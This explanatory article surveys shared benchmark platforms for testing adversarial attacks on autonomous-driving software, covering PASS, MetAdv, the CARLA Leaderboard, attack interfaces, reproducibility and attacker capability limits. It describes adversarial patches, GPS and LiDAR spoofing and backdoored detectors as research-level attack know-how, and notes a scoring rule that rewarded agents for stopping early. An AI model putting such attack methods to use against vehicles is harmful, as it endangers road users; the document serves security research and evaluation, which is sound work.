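# Shared Benchmark Platforms for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving: Governance and Reproducibility

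## What is a shared attack benchmark for driving systems, and why was one proposed?

A shared attack benchmark for driving systems is a common set of software, test roads and measures that research groups use to test attacks on self-driving vehicles and compare the results. The target is a driving stack, the complete software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a system's inputs, surroundings or components, made to cause wrong behaviour. The best-known kind uses an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern computed to mislead a vision model. Such a patch might keep a camera-based system from detecting a stop sign.

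Researchers have mostly tested such attacks on their own set-ups. Each group chose a model, a road or a set of images, and a definition of success, so their success rates were hard to compare. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tallied the field's testing methods in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a structured survey) and found that most papers never checked whether an attack changed how the vehicle drove. To fix this, the team, from UC Irvine, Baidu Security and the University at Buffalo, proposed a common platform and built a prototype named PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security). Their reasoning depends on how much software lies between the misled camera and a crash.

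### From camera frame to brakes

When a camera frame shows a truck ahead, a detector, typically a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A tracker matches those boxes with the ones from earlier frames, which gives the truck a continuous history that one missed detection does not erase. Detection and tracking are both part of perception. Many stacks also use sensor fusion, which merges the camera's results with those of radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A localization module works out the vehicle's own position. Prediction estimates where the truck will be over the next moments, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control issues the steering, throttle and braking commands.

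Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in another *SoK*, stress that each module depends on the correctness of the one before it, so an early error can eventually cause a sudden stop or a collision. End-to-end designs don't have this chain, because one model maps images more or less directly to driving actions. In 2022, Shen and colleagues treated such designs as demonstrations only, but Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, call them one of the most active directions in the field.

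An attacker can intervene before the frame exists, by changing the scene: the surface of an object, its shape, or where it stands. Shen and colleagues found this route in 63.0 percent of the attacks they listed. Another 27.8 percent went through a sensor, for example with light aimed at the camera, sound that disturbs its stabiliser, or false GPS signals. The remaining route lies inside the system, through malicious software or tampered training data, and accounted for 11.1 percent. (The shares overlap slightly.)

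Which of these routes an attacker can use depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can reach and wants. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole design, including the model's internals. In a black-box setting, the attacker has no access to any of it, and gray-box settings lie in between. Two thirds of the listed attacks assumed white-box knowledge, and fewer than one in ten were black-box. These assumptions deserve scepticism. In a *SoK* on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point to a GPS attack that needs the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. A benchmark that ranked that attack next to a black-box one without noting the difference would mislead its readers.

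### Component-level and system-level evaluation

Component-level evaluation measures an attack's effect on one model, such as missed detections per frame, while system-level evaluation measures its effect on how the whole vehicle drives, such as collisions or stop-line violations. System-level evaluation needs a closed loop, meaning a test in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors see next. If the car brakes, for example, a truck ahead grows more slowly in the following frames, which a fixed set of photographs cannot reproduce. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) lists what system-level evaluation requires: an outcome measure such as the collision rate, the rest of the pipeline around the attacked model, closed-loop control, and the driving scenario that the attack targets.

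The two levels can give very different results. A detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the tracker may continue to track the object despite the missed detections. *PASS*, an April 2022 workshop paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues, describes a contest in which teams designed patches for the side of a truck, meant to make a simulated vehicle drive into it. One patch defeated the detector more than 60 percent of the time but did not cause a crash, because the tracker continued to track the truck.

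Some rough arithmetic makes that failure less surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that a tracker drops an object only after 30 missed frames in a row and that each miss is independent of the last. A patch that works in 60 percent of frames would then succeed in all 30 frames of a given run about once in 4.5 million tries. At 98 percent, it would do so a little over half the time. Real misses cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so a real attacker's odds are better. Still, a patch can fool the detector in most frames and fail to disturb tracking, and Hu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that even a 98 percent success rate against the detector can be too low.

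Component-level tests are still useful because they take few resources and help to locate the weakness. But they can't support a claim about crashes, and when Shen and colleagues ran stop-sign attacks at both the component and system levels, the results often disagreed.

### Three ways to repeat a result

A benchmark is also supposed to make results repeatable, and that word covers several different checks. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society that publishes journals and conference proceedings, awards badges to papers whose results have survived a check, and ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines the terms:

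- Repeatability: the same team gets the same result with the same setup.
- Reproducibility: a different team gets the same result with the original setup, using the authors' own artifacts.
- Replicability: a different team gets the same result with a setup of its own.

Artifacts are the code, data, models or hardware designs released with a paper, although ACM's definition covers only digital objects. "The same result" means agreement within a stated precision, so two simulated runs need not match exactly.

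ACM used to define "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round, but swapped them to match other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A "Results Replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 therefore certifies what ACM now calls reproduction. People also often use "reproducibility" loosely for all of these checks.

### Hostile traffic without an attacker

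The word "adversarial" also turns up in a neighbouring kind of test that has little to do with security. Geng and colleagues built a closed-loop platform in which another car behaves as awkwardly as possible. Each test runs twice. In the first run the surrounding traffic replays a recorded segment while the platform logs the path of the vehicle under test. Before the second run, a prediction model proposes 32 candidate paths for one nearby car, and the platform picks the path with the highest value of

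Score = p · c^(w_c) · e^(−w_j · J)

where p is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, c is larger the sooner the path leads to a collision, J penalises jerky motion, and the two weights w_c and w_j set the balance. The result is a plausible but dangerous manoeuvre. Under this traffic the scores of the two driving models they tested, UniAD and VAD, fell sharply.

The difficult car in this test comes from a search for rare situations, not from an attacker. The search uses the tested vehicle's recorded path. In a security test, researchers would have to explain how another driver could have known that path, which they don't have to do here. Shen and colleagues make the same objection to earlier simulation-based safety testing, which had no threat models, so researchers could not readily use it to compare attacks and defences.

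The manoeuvre alone doesn't show whether a test is an attack. Zhang and colleagues also review security papers in which an attacker drives a real car along a computed path to disrupt the victim's predictions. These count as attacks because the papers specify an adversary with a goal and limited means.

### What the 2022 survey counted

Shen and colleagues searched the leading security, computer-vision, machine-learning and robotics venues for 2017 to 2021 and added some well-known papers from elsewhere, for a total of 53. They excluded work that altered digital images without arguing that an attacker could do the same to a real vehicle, so the sample leans towards papers with a stronger claim to practical relevance.

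Of the 63 evaluated entries, 16 (25.4 percent) included a system-level test. There are more entries than papers because the survey counted entries in two tables, 54 for attacks and 9 for defences, and a paper could appear more than once. One paper has three attack entries, for object detection, traffic-light detection and camera localization, and one defence entry. The survey also reports that 90.5 percent of entries had a component-level test and 74.6 percent had only that. These percentages imply that 47 entries had only a component-level test, ten had both kinds, and six had only a system-level test.

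For camera object detection, the most heavily studied target, the share was only 7.4 percent. The PASS workshop paper reports a less extreme figure for a preliminary sample, in which 20 of 23 papers tested only the component. The two counts cover different sets of papers, though, because the PASS list includes two attacks on traffic lights.

The survey compared driving with two related fields. Earlier reviews had found system-level tests in 100 percent of attack papers on drones and 94 percent of those on speech recognition and speaker identification. The comparison is slightly unfair to driving research, because the 25.4 percent for driving includes defences while the other figures cover only attacks. But even if all 16 system-level driving entries were attacks, the share would rise only to about 30 percent. Cost matters more and explains the gap fairly well, though it doesn't make the untested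 claims any stronger. An attack on a speech system mostly needs sound, and researchers can evaluate it digitally, while a full test vehicle cost about $250,000 by the survey's estimate and needs a track where it can crash safely.

These numbers describe the field as it stood in 2021, and later surveys do not update them directly. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from 9,748 search hits for January 2017 to January 2024. They cut these to 1,125 by venue and then to 30 by title and abstract, added papers by following citations to reach 50, and kept 21 after reading them in full. The resulting 42 percent is not evidence of a rise since 2021, because the search specifically targeted system-level attacks, it covered drones as well as cars, and some papers were excluded for other reasons,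 such as not targeting a deep-learning model.

Khan and colleagues divided 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 differently, by whether they used simulation, a dataset or the real world, but still list limited real-world testing among the main gaps. Zhang and colleagues provide the most telling recent count, from a review of 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on drones and ground robots as well as cars. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization, the original authors had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. This measure differs from Shen's, but it also suggests that researchers tend to test a component without the other parts of the system that might correct its errors.

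### The case for a common platform

Much of the work in a system-level test is the same whatever the attack. Researchers have to connect a driving stack to a simulator, place objects in the simulated world or alter the sensor data, and record what the vehicle does. Shen and colleagues argued that groups were repeatedly building the same tools, since attacks share a small number of entry points, and that the community might as well build them once. Three years later, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) noted that researchers often still had to supply the additional software, sensors and vehicle themselves. That study avoided some of this work by using driving agents (stacks packaged for a simulator benchmark) from the public CARLA Leaderboard competition.

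This argument seems sound, though the saving is largest for attacks that fit an existing entry point, such as a patch on a sign, and smaller for attacks on a sensor that the simulator models poorly or not at all.

The survey also argues that two collision rates can be compared only if both tests used the same scenario (the fixed description of road, traffic, weather, light, speed and starting position) and calculated the metric in the same way. For example, a patch that hides an obstacle until the car is 30 metres away may do little harm on a slow local street but cause a crash on a highway, where the car needs much more distance to brake.

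That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the stack also matters. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack. A published attack turns small errors in a parked car's detected position into a large error in its predicted movement. Apollo may skip prediction for an object that is hardly moving, which would leave the attack no prediction to distort. The choice of scenarios can also bias a comparison. Some attacks, such as some of those on prediction, do damage only in carefully arranged traffic, so a fixed list of ordinary scenes would make them look harmless.

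The more serious worry is that a shared platform can spread the same error to everyone who uses it. When ten groups each build their own test, they make different mistakes, and disagreement between their results is at least a warning. If all ten use one platform, its mistakes affect every result and there is no disagreement to reveal them. *ALLUDE* (2026), which presents a newer evaluation system for adversarial patches, describes one such error. A physical patch should look the same from every viewpoint in a scene, and an evaluation method that lets its appearance vary between views overstates the strength of the attack and understates the strength of defences. This error comes from a testing method rather than from any one shared platform, but a platform that adopted the method would pass the error on to all its users. An oversimplified default stack could do similar damage by leaving out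 the smoothing and cross-checking that real systems have.

Even if the absolute numbers were wrong, the rankings might still be correct if the error inflated every attack's results equally. But a fault in how patches appear would favour patches over other attacks, such as false GPS signals, and change the rankings too.

Sharing a platform still has benefits, because outsiders can inspect open code and one correction can reach everybody. But agreement between results from the same platform is limited evidence. If two groups run the same adversarial patch on the same software and get the same collision rate, they have reproduced the result along with any error in the software. Replicating it requires a different simulator or a real car.

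## Which platforms exist, who runs them and who can use them?

A second team needs access to a shared platform to reproduce a result from it. Researchers outside the PASS team have to ask its developers for the code.

### PASS since 2022

In April 2022, Hu and colleagues promised to open-source PASS completely. They invited other groups to contribute driving stacks, scenarios and new attack interfaces (the defined points where users can insert an attack). They also hoped to agree with other researchers on standards for the data passed between a stack's modules, so that a group could plug in its own design.

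Outside users had already tried the prototype in two hacking contests that the developers ran in 2020 and 2021, with more than 100 participating teams. After the 2021 contest, the developers asked the five winning teams for feedback. All five said the platform had helped them solve the challenges, but two suggested turning it into an online service because it needed so much computing power. The developers then planned to maintain a remote evaluation service themselves, for research groups without the hardware.

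More than three years later, a copy of the PASS project page from 17 November 2025 still described the code release as in a "selected-group collaboration stage". The page had a repository link for invited collaborators and an e-mail address for access requests. Elsewhere it still had the words "code available soon". The team did not use the page to explain the restriction, list any criteria for choosing collaborators or mention the remote service.

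The UC Irvine research group also has a public repository named "pass-2022", but the project page does not mention it and directs collaborators to a different one. The repository is therefore not evidence that the team has released the whole platform.

Work on PASS has continued. Autoware Foundation's *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a UC Irvine student's project to build an adversarial scenario generator on top of PASS. The generator targets Autoware, an open-source driving stack, and uses CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. The article describes a separate plan for a Cloud-based Autonomous Driving Systems Research Infrastructure (CADRI), which grew partly out of a workshop at UC Irvine in March 2025. CADRI would let researchers run large tests without buying specialised hardware, much as the remote PASS service would have. But the article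 presents CADRI as a general testing platform and does not say it will run PASS.

Selective access is better than none, since a collaborator can rerun a PASS test and may find mistakes in it. But the team decides who gets access, so a group that doubts a published PASS result may have to ask the people who published it for access. Outsiders can attempt a replication with their own simulator, because the 2022 papers describe the design in some detail. If their result differs, though, they will struggle to tell whether the attack, the stack or the platform caused the difference.

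### The other platforms

MetAdv is the closest to PASS in ambition. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links simulation to real vehicles, includes 33 attacks and supports several commercial cars. Most of the team works at Beihang University in Beijing. Their three-page paper links to a demonstration video but names no code repository or licence. It also reports no test results, so readers must rely on the developers' account of how well the parts work together.

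The CARLA Leaderboard is much more open, but it tests driving agents and has no track for attacks. CARLA lists the CARLA team and the Embodied AI Foundation as its developers. The team consists of two non-profit organisations, that foundation and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. Anyone can download the code and the practice routes. Approved teams can also have an agent tested on the organisers' cloud machines for free, up to 20 times a month. The service now runs through EvalAI, although an older CARLA guide, *Submitting an agent*, describes submission through a different host, AlphaDrive.

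Several other projects use CARLA only to produce images. CARLA-A3, from the Fraunhofer research organisation and the car supplier Continental, places altered traffic signs in a simulated street and measures how well an object detector detects them. *Demo* (Lan, Choong and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for two demonstrations. One would repeat the same scene with patches from four attack methods, and the other would show clean and altered stop signs in different weather. The paper states that open-source tools for such work were missing and that it filled the gap, but it links only to a video and gives no repository or licence.

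CARLA-GeAR, from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, generates sets of realistic images for testing vision models against adversarial patches. Other groups have used it, which is better evidence of access than a paper's promise to release the tool. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which presents a defence against patches, used one of its billboard scenes and placed different objects in it at random to vary the tests. *Car-STAGE* (2025), which presents another data generator for CARLA, treats CARLA-GeAR as one of its closest predecessors but criticizes such tools for not improving the CARLA software itself.

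REAP and PADetBench are also component-level benchmarks. REAP places patches on photographs of real road signs and adjusts the patches for perspective and lighting. PADetBench compares physical attacks on object detectors in simulated scenes.

*ADSecData Platform* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2025) offers a first common dataset and a four-stage method for creating security datasets, but not a simulator. Its case study covers false GPS signals, manipulated LiDAR data and interference with sensors. Such recordings could help a team check whether its software detects an attack, but they cannot replace a closed-loop test.

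In the table, "none stated" means the platform's own paper or project page does not give the information, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Platform | Owner | What is tested | Access | Licence | Contribution route | Written decision rules | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | UC Irvine, Baidu Security, University at Buffalo | Attacks and defences, mainly at system level | Selected collaborators, by e-mail | None stated | By invitation | None stated | Prototype described in 2022; full public release unconfirmed |
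| MetAdv | Beihang University and partners | Attacks on single models, whole stacks and real vehicles | Demonstration video | None stated | None stated | None stated | Paper, 2025 |
| CARLA Leaderboard | CARLA team and Embodied AI Foundation | Driving agents at system level, without attacks | Public code; free hosted tests for approved teams | Simulator: MIT for code, CC-BY for assets | Submit an agent | Terms and conditions; submission rules | Version 2.1, March 2025 |
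| CARLA-GeAR | Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Pisa | Vision models against patches | Public tool and datasets | – | – | – | Paper, 2022 |
| CARLA-A3 | Fraunhofer and Continental | Object detectors against altered signs | Demonstration video | None stated | None stated | None stated | Demonstration, February 2024 |
| ADSecData | Tallinn University of Technology and partners | Driving data with attacks inserted | Described as open-source | – | – | – | First dataset, 2025 |
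| REAP | UC Berkeley and Microsoft | Sign detectors against patches | Public code | – | – | – | Paper, 2023 |
| PADetBench | Northwestern Polytechnical University and Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Object detectors against physical attacks | Public code | – | – | – | Paper, 2024 |

None of these platforms clearly offers system-level attack tests that any group can download and run. PASS and MetAdv are designed for such tests, but outsiders cannot simply download either platform in full. The Leaderboard has public code and measures how the whole vehicle drives, but it does not accept attacks. The tools with the clearest public access test attacks only at the component level.

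Newer work has not obviously closed this gap. Apart from MetAdv, additions since mid-2025 include ALLUDE, a system for evaluating patches, and a hostile-traffic platform by Geng and colleagues. The hostile-traffic platform runs on MetaDrive, a lightweight traffic simulator, and assumes no attacker.

### Borrowing the Leaderboard for attacks

Some researchers have worked around the gap by running the Leaderboard's code on their own machines. They cannot use the official service for attacks on the scene, because teams submit only an agent. According to CARLA's *Submitting an agent to the Leaderboard 2.1*, the service overwrites a team's changes to the Leaderboard code or to Scenario Runner, the program that runs the traffic situations, so a researcher who added a stop sign with an adversarial patch to a route would lose it on submission.

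Attack researchers can still use the competition as a source of targets. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* uses CARLA partly because open-source models for other realistic simulators are rare, whereas many Leaderboard teams have published both their code and their trained models. Under CARLA's *Terms and conditions* (2020), the organisers may inspect a submission but will not disclose its code without the team's consent. Researchers can therefore study only the agents whose teams chose to share them, and these may not be typical of all entries.

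Results from borrowed code also need careful labelling. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, evaluated three published attacks using the scoring method of Leaderboard 1.0. It ran them on a single 1,130-metre route from longest6, another CARLA benchmark. The 20 public test routes in CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* total 205.9 kilometres, or about 10 kilometres each. A short route is reasonable for studying an attack closely, but the result is not comparable with an official Leaderboard score, even though the scoring method is the same. The researchers also ran the test themselves, so the organisers did not check the result.

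### Who makes the decisions

The people in charge of a platform decide who can use it, which tests count and when the rules change. A platform can be run by a single laboratory, a competition host, the maintainers of a public repository, or a foundation governed by its members. A project can also combine these arrangements, as CARLA does by developing its simulator in a public repository and running the Leaderboard as a competition.

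A single laboratory can change every part of a platform at once. The PASS developers had to modify the simulator, the driving stack and the bridge (the software that carries sensor data and commands between the two) to make attacks possible. Separate projects would have needed to coordinate those changes. A laboratory can also connect the platform to its own equipment, and the PASS team lists two vehicles for this purpose, a converted Lincoln MKZ and a car-sized chassis. PASS has partners at three institutions, but access requests go to one professor at UC Irvine, so access works as it would in a laboratory project.

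Laboratories are less suited to judging attacks impartially, because they often design attacks themselves. For example, MetAdv includes a vehicle camouflage attack named DAS, and three of MetAdv's authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced DAS. Teams naturally start with methods they know, so this overlap is no sign of unfair treatment. But if MetAdv ever ranked DAS against rival attacks, outsiders would have good reason to rerun the comparison, which would require the code.

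A competition host is better placed to enforce common conditions. CARLA runs every official submission on the same type of cloud machine and keeps the evaluation routes secret, so teams can't tune an agent to the test. A host can also correct a bad rule for everyone at once. The Leaderboard's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. In version 2.0 the penalties compounded, and teams discovered that an agent could score higher by stopping early than by trying to finish, because driving further risked more infractions.

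Suppose, for illustration, that an agent commits one infraction in every tenth of the route and that each one multiplies the factor by 0.7. An agent that finishes the route has ten infractions and scores

100 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8.

If it stops after 30 percent, it has only three, and scores

30 × 0.7³ ≈ 10.3.

In version 2.1, CARLA replaced the compounding penalty with a linear one to remove the reward for stopping early. The organisers advise against comparing scores from the two versions.

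The old formula is a particular problem for researchers who use it to evaluate attacks. An attack that made this hypothetical agent freeze after 30 percent of the route would raise its score from 2.8 to 10.3, and a reader who looked only at the score would think the agent drove better under attack. *AD$^2$* reduces this risk by also measuring route completion, the infraction penalty and the distance from the lane centre. More broadly, competition hosts write rules for their own contests, and those rules may be poorly suited to other purposes.

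Another host can adapt the Leaderboard for a different purpose. The CARLA RAI Challenge, a competition on responsible AI, sets driving agents a task similar to the Leaderboard's but also assesses their robustness, carbon emissions and transparency. An attack competition could presumably reuse the Leaderboard in the same way, if someone paid for the computing and set rules for which attacks to allow.

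Users can change software from a public repository without an invitation. Under CARLA's contribution guide, newcomers check the list of open issues and then send a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or decline. If they decline, the contributor can keep a separate version. The simulator's MIT licence allows anyone to copy, alter and redistribute the code, and the CC-BY licence allows reuse of the assets (such as maps and vehicle models) with credit. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a commercial graphics engine with its own terms.

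This arrangement works well for repairs, because anyone can read a proposed fix and try it. It works less well for settling which test everyone should use. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* used CARLA 0.9.10, Leaderboard 2.1 builds on 0.9.14, and MetAdv builds on 0.9.15. Each version may suit its project, but "tested in CARLA" could refer to any of them, with or without local changes. Maintainers can recommend a version, but they can't require researchers to use it.

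A foundation run by its members can settle such questions through committees. One example is Eclipse openPASS, which simulates traffic to assess the safety of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. It is unrelated to PASS, despite the similar name, and was not designed for adversarial attacks. The project is hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit for open-source projects, which set up a working group for organisations interested in the simulator. In an Eclipse working group, a steering committee of members' representatives sets priorities and the budget. The project's committers make decisions about the code, having earned the right to change it through earlier contributions. Companies can therefore influence the project's direction but cannot simply buy a change to the software.

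Foundations can also give academics access to material they could not easily produce alone. The UC Irvine researchers obtained detailed maps and realistic test scenarios through an Autoware Foundation working group, and used them to check their own testing tools. In return, two of the students reorganised about 15 percent of Autoware's ROS nodes, the separate programs that make up the stack.

The likely difficulty for an attack benchmark is that members may build the systems it tests. A carmaker might pay for a common simulator but object to a public table ranking its stack as the easiest to crash. Committees also take time to agree, and an attack can become outdated in the meantime. The Eclipse division of powers would only partly help, since choosing which results to publish is more a matter of policy than of code.

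## How does a platform take in a new kind of attack?

A researcher adds a new attack to a shared platform through its attack interface. The interface's design determines which attacks can be added and how much power the simulated attacker has.

### PASS's modules and interfaces

Shen and colleagues divide PASS into six modules. One is the driving stack under test, another is the simulated car with its surroundings, and the bridge connects the two. Attack plugins and defence plugins, the pieces of code that contributors write, have a module each. The remaining module calculates the results. (Hu and colleagues count five because they treat attacks and defences as one.)

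Users of PASS set up a test by editing text files. One file lists the parts of the stack, such as the detector and the tracker. Others describe the scenario, including the car's starting position and sensors, the road, and nearby vehicles and pedestrians. PASS also has three interfaces for adding attacks. Contributors pass their attack to a Python function, so someone with a new stop-sign pattern doesn't have to rewrite the simulator.

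The physical-world interface loads flat or three-dimensional objects into the simulated scene. It suits attacks that change the scene, such as a patch on a stop sign or a 3D-printed obstacle that confuses a LiDAR detector. Researchers who use it assume that an attacker could make the object and put it in place, which can be a large assumption because PASS accepts any location. In one attack from the survey, researchers used a drone to hold a board at a particular point in the air, which made a LiDAR detector miss the vehicle in front. That board is as easy to place in a simulator as a poster on a wall, even though an attacker on a real road would need the drone.

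The sensor interface lets a contributor change data on the bridge by registering a function, which the platform applies to the sensor data before the stack receives them. This suits attacks that go through a sensor, such as false GPS signals or false radar readings. The contributor simulates the attack's effect on the data but not the device that causes it, so the test is only as realistic as the contributor's knowledge of what the device can do.

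The cyber-layer interface, which Hu and colleagues call "AD-internal", adds or replaces components inside the stack. A contributor could swap the detector for a backdoored copy, which has been trained to misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. The same interface can add a defence, such as a component that checks whether two sensors agree. For an attack, the researcher assumes that the attacker has already tampered with the training or put malware on the car's computer. The test can show what happens after that, but not how hard the tampering or installation would be.

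Sometimes researchers can't obtain an attack. Shen and colleagues tried to reproduce a stop-sign attack named Seeing Isn't Believing, whose code was not public, and could not match its published strength. So they made the detector miss the sign at the rates the attack's developers had reported for each distance and angle, which ranged from 32 to 94 percent. This allowed a system-level test, but rain and low sun could not affect the result because there was no altered sign in front of the camera. Average rates also don't show whether the misses came in long runs, which matters a great deal to a tracker.

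### MetAdv's layers

Liu and colleagues built MetAdv in three layers on top of CARLA. The top layer is a common programming interface where users can combine attacks and test controls as modules. The middle layer deploys the scenario, controls the simulated vehicles and produces the sensor data. The bottom layer passes commands to physical vehicles, from small laboratory robots to a Tesla Model 3. When a person takes part in the test, MetAdv can also record brain activity, eye movements and how often the driver takes over.

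MetAdv includes 23 digital attacks, which make tiny changes directly to the sensor data, and ten physical attacks, which apply camouflage patterns to objects such as vehicles. A digital attacker must be able to alter the camera's output, while a physical attacker needs access only to the object's surface.

The physical attacks use two renderers, programs that turn a three-dimensional scene into an image. To design a camouflage pattern, a researcher adjusts it again and again so that the detector's confidence falls. This is much quicker with a differentiable renderer, which calculates how a small change in the texture would change each pixel. If s is the detector's confidence, I the image and T the texture, the chain rule gives the direction of the next adjustment:

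∂s/∂T = (∂s/∂I) · (∂I/∂T)

The detector supplies the factor ∂s/∂I and the differentiable renderer supplies ∂I/∂T. Ordinary game graphics, such as CARLA's, don't provide ∂I/∂T but can draw a whole street. Liu and colleagues therefore render the camouflage with the differentiable renderer and the unaltered background with CARLA's, then combine the two.

Combining images could introduce an error. If the light on the vehicle doesn't match the light in the street, the detector may lose confidence whatever pattern is on the vehicle. A simple control would be to draw the vehicle in its original paint by the same method. If detection gets worse for that vehicle too, the camouflage can't be the whole cause.

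MetAdv can also make the traffic dangerous. A large language model picks a nearby road user whose behaviour could endanger the tested car, and the platform adds other vehicles on risky paths. Users can combine this traffic with a digital or physical attack. Because the traffic alone could cause a crash, researchers should run the same traffic without the attack before they blame the attack.

### How strong may a simulated attacker be?

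The sensor interface is a harder problem because a contributor's function can return almost any data, and neither PASS paper describes a limit. In an earlier study, Shen and others modelled GPS spoofing as the ability to choose any position, which would let an attacker move the car's reported position by a kilometre between two readings. A simulator can't establish whether a real receiver would follow such a jump, so that has to be measured.

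The interface needs a capability model, a rule that converts what the attacker asks for into what a device could deliver. Work on LiDAR spoofing shows why this rule has to come from measurements. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor so that it records points where there is no object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) put the limit at 60 reliable points but noted that better equipment could raise it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) put it at 200. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) improved the equipment and injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees on the same type of sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16.

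The pattern of false points matters as well as their number. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could create a phantom car by placing points in a chosen pattern. Sato and colleagues measured point injection on seven LiDARs and found this possible only on the VLP-16. Another Velodyne model fires two pulses at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, so an attacker can't predict what to send. The number of false points ranged from 28 on one of these newer sensors to 19,182 on another, the Livox Horizon. A platform that limited only the number of points would therefore make the Horizon look like the easiest sensor on which to create a phantom car, even though an attacker can't choose the pattern there.

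Even on the VLP-16, placement was imprecise. In simplified form, the distance at which point i appears in frame t is

r′(i, t) = r(i) + a(t) + b(i, t)

where r is the distance the attacker wants. The error a shifts the whole pattern from one frame to the next, by about 35 centimetres in these measurements, and b moves individual points within a frame by about 10 centimetres. A platform could apply these errors to every LiDAR plugin for that sensor and discard any points beyond the measured number and angle. Contributors would then ask for a pattern and receive a realistic version of it.

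Some limits on attacks stay valid longer than others. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists three that a platform could enforce: one point per laser ray, placement only at the sensor's fixed vertical angles, and a horizontal range of about 10 degrees. The rules on rays and vertical angles follow from how many scanning LiDARs work. The 10-degree limit reflects the attacker's equipment, and Sato and colleagues had already exceeded it by a wide margin.

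A capability model can also underestimate attackers. Newer LiDARs are still vulnerable despite the results on chosen patterns. Sato and colleagues also found that rapid pulses can scatter the real points, even without matching the sensor's timing, so that an object disappears from the data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) treats varied timing and pulse signatures as only partial protection. Attackers can also use electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports more than 16,000 false points from this method, but notes that such counts are comparable only for the same LiDAR model at the same rotation speed.

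*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) builds limits of this kind into a component-level benchmark of 195 recorded drives. Its phantom cars have 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points, and the software discards false points that lie behind real objects. For attacks that erase objects, the share of points removed is based on hardware measurements and ranges from 90 to 100 percent, depending on the width of the target area. The simulated device also fails to fire in some frames, with a probability that depends on distance.

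The limit on attack size changed the comparison between detectors. When the phantom car kept a fixed position relative to the tested car, the smallest attack fooled CenterPoint, which processes one frame at a time, in 11 percent of cases and MSF-8f, which combines eight frames, in 14 percent. The largest attack fooled them in 10 and 39 percent of cases, respectively. A benchmark that stopped at 200 points would have made the two detectors look about equally resistant.

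The ATLAS team may still overestimate what an attacker can do. They insert the shape of a real car into recordings from Waymo's LiDAR. An attacker would need to spoof a chosen pattern to do this, and Sato and colleagues achieved chosen patterns only on another LiDAR, the VLP-16. The team acknowledges that it has not yet checked its findings with real spoofing hardware.

Until such checks exist, it is probably best to report results at several attack strengths. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports results for attacks of 10 to 200 points, in steps of 10, so readers who doubt that an attacker could place 200 points can look up the result for 60.

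### A record for a stop-sign patch

A contributor also has to tell other researchers what the attack is and how to test it. The papers on PASS and MetAdv contain no submission form, so the record below is a proposal. Users of those platforms already choose some of its fields as settings. The stack, scenario and expected result follow Shen and colleagues' test of ShapeShifter, a published adversarial stop sign. The limits, query budget and seeds are illustrative.

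| Field | Example entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker knows the detector's internals, can cover one stop sign and has no access to the car | Proposed |
| Attack | Image of the altered sign | Existing (PASS, MetAdv) |
| Location | Stop sign at one intersection | Existing (PASS) |
| Size and placement limits | Flat, no larger than the sign's face, fixed for the whole run | Proposed |
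| Driving stack | Faster R-CNN detector with a confidence threshold of 0.3; tracker drops a sign after 40 missed frames at 20 frames a second; no map | Existing (PASS, MetAdv) |
| Scenario | Straight urban road at noon in sunshine; 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 mph | Existing (PASS, MetAdv) |
| Query budget | 5,000 trials on a private copy of the detector, none on the test scenarios | Proposed |
| Random seeds | One for creating the pattern and ten for the runs, all listed | Proposed |
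| Controls | Unpatched sign; sign with a random pattern of the same size and colours | Proposed |
| Measures | Share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line; share of frames in which the detector misses the sign | Existing (PASS) |
| Expected result | Car crosses the line in all ten runs at 10 mph and in none at 15 to 30 mph | Proposed |

"Existing" means that the platform has such a setting or measure, not that its developers require contributors to publish the value.

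The details of the stack matter because another team could get a different result with the same patch. Forty missed frames last two seconds, and in that time a car travels about 9 metres at 10 mph or 27 metres at 30 mph. If the tracker dropped the sign after half a second, the same patch might succeed at higher speeds.

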